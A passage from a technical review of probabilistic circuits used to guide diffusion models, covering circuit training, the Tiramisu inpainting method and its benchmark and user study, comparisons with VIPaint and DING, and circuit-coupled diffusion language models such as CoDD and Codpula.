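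On patches of small ImageNet pictures, the new rule reached a higher likelihood than full-batch expectation-maximisation, the older mini-batch rule and Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks. The method is now called anemone. A later version of *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning* (Liu, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2026) extends the comparison to language and DNA, with the same outcome.

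Other work makes larger circuits practical. In an ordinary layer, each of $h$ sum nodes connects to all $h$ nodes below it, which takes $h^2$ weights. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) replace this layer with a short sequence of sparse ones, which for images needs about $3h^{3/2}$ operations. At their largest size, $h = 16{,}384$, this reduces the count from 268 million to 6 million. They start from random weights and use plain expectation-maximisation, yet beat earlier circuits that relied on distillation. On 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures, their circuit needs 3.74 bits per colour value, against 3.80 for the best distilled one. Neural networks still do much better. When the test preserves all colour information, the circuit needs 4.33 bits and a diffusion model 3.40.

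These figures come from circuits that model each 8 × 8 patch separately. They don't measure how well a circuit captures dependence between distant parts of an image, which it must do when half a face is missing.

Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, measure dependence directly by dividing the pixels of 16 × 16 crops into two groups and measuring how many bits of information one group carries about the other. A circuit with $h$ hidden states can represent at most $\log_2 h$ bits of this information, so each doubling of $h$ raises the limit by one bit. The amount the circuits learned rose by only 0.23 bits per doubling on average. With 2,048 states, the limit is 11 bits and the circuits had learned 3.62, while the images themselves contain at least 8.37 by a neural network's estimate. This shortfall matters more for inpainting than a slightly worse likelihood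 would, because the circuit must infer the missing part of an image from the known part. However, the measurements were made on pixels, and circuits trained on VQ-GAN codes may behave differently.

The same experiments cast doubt on the need for distillation. Shao and Liu prove that hidden states which start out identical stay identical under the usual training rules, so the starting weights have to make them differ. Both distillation and random noise can do this. With anemone as the optimiser, a fixed recipe for random starting weights beat distillation at five of seven circuit sizes. The margins were small, at most 4 units of log-likelihood per image out of roughly 2,500. Choosing among several starting points after two passes through the data beat both methods at every size.

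Large circuits can also overfit, especially with few training images. Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, attribute this to solutions where a small change in the weights sharply lowers the likelihood. They penalize this sharpness, measured by the sum of the second derivatives. This sum is impractical to compute exactly for a neural network, but in a circuit it follows from the flows that training already computes.

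### From pixel evidence to code evidence

With a trained circuit, generation can begin. A guided step starts from the soft evidence described earlier, one weight function $w_j$ per pixel. The circuit now needs a weight for each possible code $z$ at each grid position $i$. Liu and colleagues define it as

$$w_i^{\text{code}}(z) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{\tilde{x}_0} q(\tilde{z}_0^{i}=z\mid \tilde{x}_0)\,\prod_j w_j(\tilde{x}_0^{j}),$$

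where $q$ is the encoder's distribution over codes, and $Z_i$ makes the weights add up to 1. In words, this is the average output of the encoder over all images, each counted according to how well its pixels fit the evidence.

The sum has far too many terms to compute, so the method estimates it from four samples. Each sample keeps the known pixels and draws every missing pixel independently from its bell curve. The encoder processes the four images, and the average of its four distributions at each position becomes the evidence for the code at that position.

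The circuit then runs its forward and backward passes over 256 variables instead of 196,608. To return to pixels, Liu and colleagues draw eight grids of codes from the circuit's constrained posterior, decode each one, and average the predictions. They report that four to eight samples are enough for a clear gain.

### Blending the two predictions

The other prediction comes from CoPaint. For each pixel $i$ and value $v$, the blend is a weighted geometric mean,

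$$p(\tilde{x}_0^{i}=v\mid x_t,x_0^{k})\;\propto\; p_{\text{diffusion}}(v)^{\alpha}\;p_{\text{circuit}}(v)^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the blending weight. Liu and colleagues take the rule from GeLaTo and from earlier work on combining generative models.

Suppose the diffusion model gives a black-or-white pixel a 0.30 probability of being white, and the circuit gives 0.468, the result of the earlier worked example. With $\alpha = 0.83$, white gets $0.30^{0.83}\times0.468^{0.17} = 0.324$ and black gets $0.70^{0.83}\times0.532^{0.17} = 0.668$. Dividing each by their sum gives white a probability of 0.33.

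An ordinary weighted average would also give 0.33 here. The two rules differ more when one model assigns a value almost no probability. If the circuit's estimate were 0.001, the average would still be 0.25, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.13. The circuit can therefore suppress such a value even with a weight of only 17%. For a colour value on a continuous scale, if both models give bell curves of equal width, the geometric mean is centred on the weighted average of their centres, so 100 from the diffusion model and 160 from the circuit blend to about 110.

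The exponents add up to 1 because both predictions already take the noisy image and the known pixels into account, and multiplying them without exponents would count that evidence twice. If both models gave one of two outcomes a probability of 0.30, multiplying and renormalizing would lower it to 0.16, whereas the geometric mean leaves it at 0.30.

### The schedule and the cut-off

The blending weight depends on the noise level. Generation counts down from step $T = 250$ to step 1, and at step $t$ the weight is

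$$\alpha_t = a + (b-a)\,e^{-\lambda t/T},$$

with $a = 0.8$, $b = 1.0$ and $\lambda = 2$ for all three datasets. On paper, $\alpha$ runs from 0.8 to 1. In fact it starts at $0.8 + 0.2\,e^{-2} = 0.827$, and it never gets far from there, because the method stops using the circuit once $t$ reaches a cut-off of 200 for CelebA-HQ and 235 for the other datasets.

| | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom |
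|---|---|---|
| Guided steps, out of 250 | 50 | 15 |
| α at the first guided step | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| α at the last guided step | 0.840 | 0.830 |
| Encoder runs per finished image | 200 | 60 |
| Decoder runs per finished image | 400 | 120 |

Under this schedule, the circuit has a share of about 17% in the earliest, noisiest steps and none afterwards. Its influence accumulates because every blended prediction goes into the next noisy image, from which both models then work. In one example from Liu and colleagues, two ostriches are faintly visible at step 217, while CoPaint, started from the same random noise, shows little recognisable content at that point. Later steps mostly refine detail, where the circuit helps less. A test of different cut-offs also favoured a moderate number of guided steps.

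Liu and colleagues tuned these settings on the first three validation images. For CelebA-HQ and LSUN-Bedroom, they tested on the first 100 validation images, which appear to include those three.

### What is no longer exact

Theorem 1 still holds for the query in the middle of each guided step, so the circuit's result is exact under its own distribution, given the evidence about the codes. The rest of the step is approximate, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they give up full tractability over the pixels.

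The code evidence is computed from four sampled images. Early in generation, the noisy values hardly constrain the missing pixels, so drawing them independently fills the hole with something close to static. VQ-GAN learned its codes from ordinary pictures, so its output for static may not mean much.

The formula for the evidence uses the encoder's probability of the code given the pixels in place of the probability of the pixels given the code, which Bayes' rule requires. This makes little difference for a patch that is entirely known, because both probabilities should favor much the same code, but they can favor different codes in the hole.

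The method also treats the evidence for different codes as independent. Liu and colleagues call this safe because each code represents a separate patch with its own pixels. But the encoder is a convolutional network, so each code also depends on pixels in neighboring patches. The error is probably largest along the edge of the mask, where a code can depend on both known pixels and static.

To return to pixels, the method decodes eight grids to approximate an average over all possible grids. It averages them pixel by pixel, which again discards the dependence between pixels.

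The blend is a heuristic. It doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, as conditioning on the known pixels would, and its weight has to be tuned. A geometric mean of two imperfect posteriors isn't guaranteed to be closer to the true posterior than the better of the two, so the blend has to be judged by the finished images.

One could avoid translating between pixels and codes by building the decoder into the circuit. Hadžić, Papež and Pevný (2025), in *Distillation of a tractable model from the VQ-VAE*, select a limited number of code grids, decode each into a separate distribution for every pixel, and average the results in one sum node. The result is a valid circuit over pixels, so it can condition on known pixels exactly. The approach depends on a few grids accounting for most of the probability. Their smallest model, with four codes per grid and 96 codebook entries, has about 85 million possible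 grids, and about 5% of them account for 90% of the probability. They tested the approach only on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. A CelebA-HQ portrait has $1{,}024^{256}$ possible grids, and a computer's memory could hold only a tiny fraction of them.

### Semantic fusion

Because the circuit accepts any set of weights on the codes, the evidence can come from several images instead of a single damaged one. Liu and colleagues use this for a task they call semantic fusion. They start with several reference images, each with a mask that selects a region, and try to generate a new, realistic image whose content matches all the selected regions.

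Here they skip the hard choice of the nearest codebook entry. If the encoder produces the vector $e$ at position $i$ of a reference image, code $j$ with codebook vector $e_j$ gets the weight

$$w_i^{\text{code}}(j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert e-e_j\rVert}{\lambda_{\text{sf}}}\right).$$

The temperature $\lambda_{\text{sf}}$ sets how strictly the new image must follow the reference. Suppose two codes are at distances 1 and 2 from $e$. At a temperature of 1, the nearer code gets 2.7 times the weight of the other, and the circuit can easily make the farther one more likely if it fits the rest of the picture. At 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000, which practically forces the nearer code. The distances also restore some of the geometry missing from the circuit, since codes with similar vectors get similar weights.

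Liu and colleagues show results for pairs of CelebA-HQ portraits, with five outputs per pair at different temperatures. The output faces barely resemble the references at the loosest setting and follow them closely at the strictest. Liu and colleagues suggest that other kinds of instruction, such as a text description, could also be turned into weights on codes. These examples are the only evidence for semantic fusion, with no measurements or comparison with another method.

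## Judging the results and deciding when circuit guidance is worth using

Liu and colleagues judge the finished images mainly by LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a measure of how different two images look to a person. Comparing raw pixels is a poor guide to this, since moving a photograph of grass sideways by one pixel changes nearly every value and leaves the picture looking the same. LPIPS instead passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects, and compares the network's internal activations:

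$$d(x,y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{u} \big\lVert c_l \odot (\hat{x}^{\,l}_u - \hat{y}^{\,l}_u)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\hat{x}^{\,l}_u$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ and position $u$, scaled to unit length, $N_l$ is the number of positions in that layer, and $c_l$ holds one weight per activation. Richard Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2018, fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like an original. Identical images score 0, and lower scores are better. For inpainting, the measure compares the filled-in image with the original photograph.

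### The benchmark

The benchmark uses 100 images each from CelebA-HQ, ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom, and seven types of mask, for 21 settings. Six masks have a fixed shape, such as a horizontal strip. The seventh, "Wide", is a set of 100 random patterns of thick strokes and rectangles. Besides CoPaint, RePaint and DPS, the baselines are DDNM, DDRM and Resampling, three other ways of steering a pretrained diffusion model. On each dataset, every method used the same diffusion model.

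Tiramisu has a lower LPIPS than CoPaint in 18 of the 21 settings and the lowest of all seven methods in 14. DPS is best in five of the remaining settings and CoPaint in two. Averaged over all settings, Tiramisu scores 0.421, CoPaint 0.427, DPS 0.434 and RePaint 0.459. The improvement over CoPaint is therefore about 1.4%. It varies a good deal with the mask, as the differences in LPIPS show (positive numbers favour Tiramisu):

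| Mask | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet | LSUN-Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Top | −0.005 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Expand1 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Expand2 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Vertical strip | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Horizontal strip | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Wide | 0.003 | 0.003 | −0.001 |

The gain is largest, about 2.5% on average, for Expand1, one of the masks that hide most of the picture. That fits the circuit's purpose of inferring distant content.

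Liu and colleagues give no error bars, so readers have to judge from the pattern of wins whether differences this small are real. If the 21 comparisons were independent coin tosses, the chance of 18 or more wins would be less than one in a thousand. But all seven masks on a dataset use the same circuit and largely the same 100 photographs. The count still makes pure luck unlikely, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the comparisons were independent.

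The three tuning images seem to be in two of the test sets, but this is a smaller worry. For those three alone to produce an average gain of 0.006 over 100 images, each would have to improve by 0.2, which is implausible. The gain on ImageNet, whose test images come from a separate random draw, is also about as large as the gain on CelebA-HQ.

LPIPS itself is the more serious limitation. It compares each result with a single original, although a large hole has many valid fillings. If the original bedroom had a window behind the mask, a convincing wardrobe scores badly. With one filling per image, each score depends partly on whether that filling happens to resemble the original.

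### The user study

Liu and colleagues therefore also asked people. Each evaluator saw two fillings of the same damaged image, one from Tiramisu and one from a baseline, and chose the one that looked more natural and had fewer artefacts. The study covered two masks and the three strongest baselines. The figures are Tiramisu's share of the votes minus the baseline's, in percentage points:

| Dataset and mask | CoPaint | RePaint | DPS |
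|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, Expand1 | 22 | 34 | 14 |
| CelebA-HQ, Wide | 26 | 30 | 22 |
| ImageNet, Expand1 | 32 | 20 | 24 |
| ImageNet, Wide | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| LSUN-Bedroom, Expand1 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| LSUN-Bedroom, Wide | 4 | 6 | −6 |

The one loss is to DPS, on bedrooms with the Wide mask. Liu and colleagues don't state the number of votes, but all 18 margins are even numbers, as they would be with 100 votes per comparison. In that case, a margin under about 20 points could be chance, and only three of the six margins over CoPaint would be convincing individually. Together, though, the six average 19 points, or roughly 60 votes to 40, which would be hard to explain by chance.

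In 17 of the 18 comparisons, voters preferred the method with the better LPIPS score, but the size of the LPIPS difference was a much weaker guide to the margin of the vote. On bedrooms with the Expand1 mask, Tiramisu's LPIPS is 0.061 better than RePaint's, a huge gap for this benchmark, yet the voters were almost evenly split. On portraits with the Wide mask, Tiramisu's LPIPS is only 0.003 better than CoPaint's, but it won the vote by 26 points. The 1.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how visible the improvement is. The votes are better evidence, and they suggest that people notice it fairly often on faces and ImageNet photographs and less often on bedrooms.

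### How many steps to guide, and what it costs

Guiding more steps with the circuit improves the image only up to a point. When Liu and colleagues varied the share of guided steps on CelebA-HQ with the Expand1 mask, LPIPS fell to its lowest, and best, value at around 20% and then rose. Because the latent codes have lost much of the fine detail, the circuit's predictions at late steps can easily make the image worse. Liu and colleagues show this curve only for this dataset and mask.

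At 20%, the circuit adds about 10 seconds per image, or 10% of the total time. That doesn't include the time needed to train the circuit once for each kind of image.

### Newer inpainting methods

Agarwal, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *VIPaint*, also start from the view that inpainting of large holes goes wrong early. In their diagnosis, ordinary denoising misjudges the overall structure while the image is still mostly noise and has no way to correct this afterwards. Their remedy uses no second model. For each damaged image, they fit an approximate posterior over a few intermediate noise levels, usually two. At the higher level it is a Gaussian with an adjustable mean and spread for every pixel. At the lower level its mean is

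$$\gamma\,\bar{z} + (1-\gamma)\,\mu,$$

where $\bar{z}$ is what the diffusion model predicts from the higher level, $\mu$ is an adjustable image, and $\gamma$ is an adjustable weight for each pixel. Gradient steps tune all of these until samples reproduce the known pixels and remain plausible to the diffusion model. Because both levels are tuned together, evidence from the known pixels can still change the overall structure.

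On 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures, VIPaint scores an LPIPS of 0.30 with a rotated window that hides about half the image, compared with 0.35 for CoPaint. With random masks covering 40–80% of the image, VIPaint scores 0.23 and CoPaint 0.28. A version of CoPaint that repeats steps as RePaint does comes closer, with 0.32 on the rotated window and 0.25 on the random masks. The evaluation also depends less on the luck of a single draw, because the large-mask scores average ten fillings per image and a further test records the best, mean and worst of 100. In that test, VIPaint has the best mean and gives more consistent results. Ten fillings take 3.3 minutes with VIPaint and 2.6 with CoPaint, but VIPaint spends 1.5 of its 3.3 minutes on a fit that further fillings of the same image can reuse.

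VIPaint's margins over CoPaint are far larger than Tiramisu's. But we can't use these figures to rank VIPaint against Tiramisu, because the experiments used different resolutions, diffusion models and masks, and the VIPaint paper didn't include Tiramisu among its baselines. Tiramisu's circuit trains on complete images, and the same circuit served all seven masks in the benchmark, so Agarwal and colleagues are wrong to describe Tiramisu as a supervised method that "must be trained to match a known image mask distribution". Unlike VIPaint, Tiramisu does need a circuit trained on the right kind of image.

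Speed is the main attraction of decoupled guidance, or DING, from Moufad, Bagheri Shouraki and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Zero-Shot Inpainting with Decoupled Diffusion Guidance*. CoPaint and DPS have to trace gradients back through the network, which is slow and takes a lot of memory. DING avoids this by asking the network for its noise estimate at a separate random draw $z$ of the next noisy image. The estimate then counts as a constant, everything else in the formula is Gaussian, and the next noisy image has an exact solution. The missing pixels take an ordinary denoising step. For the known pixels, in the notation used earlier, the average of the new value is

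$$(1-\gamma)\,m + \gamma\left(\sqrt{s_t}\,x_0^{k} + \sqrt{1-s_t}\;\hat{\varepsilon}(z)^{k}\right),$$

where $m$ is the diffusion model's own proposal, $\hat{\varepsilon}(z)$ is the noise estimate, and $\gamma$ here follows from the noise levels. Where RePaint adds fresh random noise to the known pixels, DING's noise comes from the network, which has seen the whole image.

DING evaluates the network twice per step, and with 50 evaluations in total, a 768 × 768 image takes 2.9 seconds on an H100 graphics processor. It works with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a large model that also accepts text prompts. At equal running time, DING beat a related model fine-tuned for inpainting on 12 million images. With the right half of a face missing, for example, its FID was 9.3 against 23.5. FID compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones, so it doesn't penalise a valid filling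 for differing from the original. But it has other limitations, such as not measuring whether a particular filling suits its photograph, and Moufad and colleagues warn against reading any of their measures in isolation. They don't compare DING with CoPaint or Tiramisu.

The choice of method today depends largely on the images. Tiramisu makes the most sense for a large collection of one kind, such as portraits, with big holes and a slow gradient-based method already in use. One round of training then serves many images, and adding 10 seconds to 100 hardly matters. For varied photographs or edits that follow a text prompt, DING is the more practical starting point. Adding Tiramisu's 10 seconds to DING's 2.9 would more than quadruple the running time, although the hardware and resolution differ. The two could in principle be combined, since Liu and colleagues point out that the circuit can be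 added to any diffusion-based method, but a gain over CoPaint doesn't establish that the circuit would improve a stronger base method.

### Back to text: Discrete Copula Diffusion and CoDD

The idea of using a circuit's exact computation began with language, and it has since been applied to diffusion language models. These models start with a row of masked tokens and fill in several at each step. Like image diffusion models, they predict each one independently. After "He is from", a model may narrow the next two words to either "San Diego" or "New York" and still produce "San York". An image model can smooth out this kind of mismatch over later steps, but a language model normally keeps the tokens it has already filled in.

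Liu, Broadrick, Niepert and Van den Broeck addressed this in *Discrete Copula Diffusion* (2025) by taking the dependence between tokens from a second model, an ordinary left-to-right language model. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how the variables depend on each other, separate from their individual distributions. The approach works, but running the second model takes a lot of compute.

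Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, replace the second language model with a circuit. Their method, CoDD (coupled discrete diffusion), multiplies the two distributions:

$$p(x_0\mid x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{circuit}}(x_0)\prod_i p_{\text{network}}(x_0^{i}\mid x_t).$$

The network's prediction for each token serves as soft evidence, so the forward pass gives $Z$ exactly. Li and colleagues cite Theorem 1 of the Tiramisu paper for this. Suppose the network gives "San" and "New" equal chances, and likewise "Diego" and "York". On its own, it produces a wrong pair half the time. If the circuit gives each correct pair a probability of 0.45 and each wrong pair 0.05, combining the two by multiplication lowers the rate of wrong pairs to 10%.

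CoDD draws all the tokens jointly from the product of the network's and circuit's predictions, which preserves the dependence between tokens, whereas Tiramisu reduces the circuit's output to separate pixel distributions before blending. CoDD also needs no blending weight. Multiplying two complete predictions would normally count shared evidence twice, but Li and colleagues train the circuit inside the product, with the network frozen, so the circuit learns what the network's predictions leave out. The circuit is a hidden Markov model with 1,024 states that covers 32 tokens at a time. Training takes about three hours on one graphics processor.

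On ground-truth continuations of Wikipedia text, CoDD gives a higher likelihood than Discrete Copula Diffusion at every context length, by about 1 nat (1.44 bits) per token. The more striking results come from Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters, when it has only 64 steps for up to 512 tokens. CoDD used entropy decoding, which commits the tokens whose predictions are most concentrated:

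| Accuracy at 64 steps (%) | Dream, entropy decoding | Dream, best other decoding rule | CoDD, entropy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.0 | 40.1 | 56.4 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 10.8 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 24.2 | 29.4 | 27.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.0 | 26.1 | 10.9 |

On GSM8K, Dream scores 56.2% in 128 steps without the circuit and does as well in 64 steps with it. Since the circuit adds only 4–5% to the running time, it nearly halves the time needed to reach a given accuracy. The rise from 34.0% somewhat overstates the circuit's benefit, though, because a different decoding rule already reaches 40.1% with no added running time. On MBPP and GPQA, changing the decoding rule improves scores more than adding the circuit does. GPQA questions have four options, so the 26.1% is about what guessing would give, and scores near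 10% suggest that many answers broke down before reaching a usable choice.

The 22-point gain on GSM8K also depends on how Dream generates text. In the main test, Dream works on the whole answer at once. When it instead completes each block of 32 tokens before starting the next, the circuit raises its 64-step score only from 24.0% to 24.9%. The gains on GSM8K are also small for LLaDA, another diffusion language model, ranging from zero to 2.3 points at 64 steps.

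### Why the circuit helps early in images and late in text

CoDD turns the circuit on only once the share of masked tokens falls below a threshold. Li and colleagues found that the circuit made the correct tokens less likely when more than about 80% of tokens were masked. Tiramisu does the opposite and uses the circuit only at the start of denoising.

Part of the reason is that the two circuits have different information. In inpainting, the circuit covers the entire image and the known pixels are available from the first step, so it can use them at full strength while the diffusion model has little more than noise. In CoDD, the question usually lies outside the 32-token window and affects the circuit only through the network's predictions. When nearly everything in the window is masked, the circuit has almost no firm evidence and pushes towards whatever 32-token passages are typical. Once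 some words are in place, the remaining problem is local fit, such as "Diego" after "San", which the circuit has learned. For images, by contrast, the latent codes represent local fit less well than anything else.

Another reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that a single fixed circuit has to average over dependence between tokens that changes during generation. This dependence is loose and abstract early on and becomes local and rigid later.

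### What "Learning to Couple" changes

In *Learning to Couple*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) act on that diagnosis by training the network and the circuit together, in a system called Codpula. The network can also adjust the circuit to the context. It outputs a small grid of positive numbers, each scaling one block of the circuit's sum weights before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The circuit's structure stays the same, so the exact computations still apply.

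On Dream, Codpula improves likelihood most when the current block is completely masked, which is where CoDD did harm. Circuit guidance for text therefore does not always have to start late. It is less clear that the fixed weights caused the harm, because a simpler version of Codpula that adapts only the input nodes, not the sum weights, also improves most at high masking. Training Dream and the circuit together may matter more than adjusting the circuit. Codpula is also compared with the original Dream, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training alone.

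Shao and colleagues also reran CoDD on GSM8K with Dream, at eight tokens per step as in CoDD's 64-step test. CoDD scored 14.8%, compared with 20.5% for Dream alone and 24.9% for Codpula. The decoding rule and maximum length differed from those in the original test, so this result doesn't refute the 56.4%, but it confirms that CoDD's benefit depends heavily on the setting.

An exact joint distribution can also help decide which tokens to commit. Codpula computes each proposed token's probability with and without the other proposals. If the two differ a lot, it holds the token back until the next step. While writing one Python function, the system proposed 16 tokens and held back four, including "numbers" and "return" from the line that checks for an empty list. A step later, with more of the function in place, three of the four hardly depended on the other proposals, so the system committed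 them. The circuit, including these checks, adds about 7–8% to the running time on LLaDA.

Avoiding dependence between tokens filled at the same time can work as well as modelling it. On the newer LLaDA 2.0, at eight tokens per step, Codpula raises accuracy on GSM8K from 36.7% to 57.9%. DUS, a fixed schedule that spreads out the positions it fills in each step, reaches 60.3% without training or a circuit, and is also slightly ahead on MATH500. Codpula leads at 16 tokens per step, but neither method solves more than 13% of the problems at that setting.
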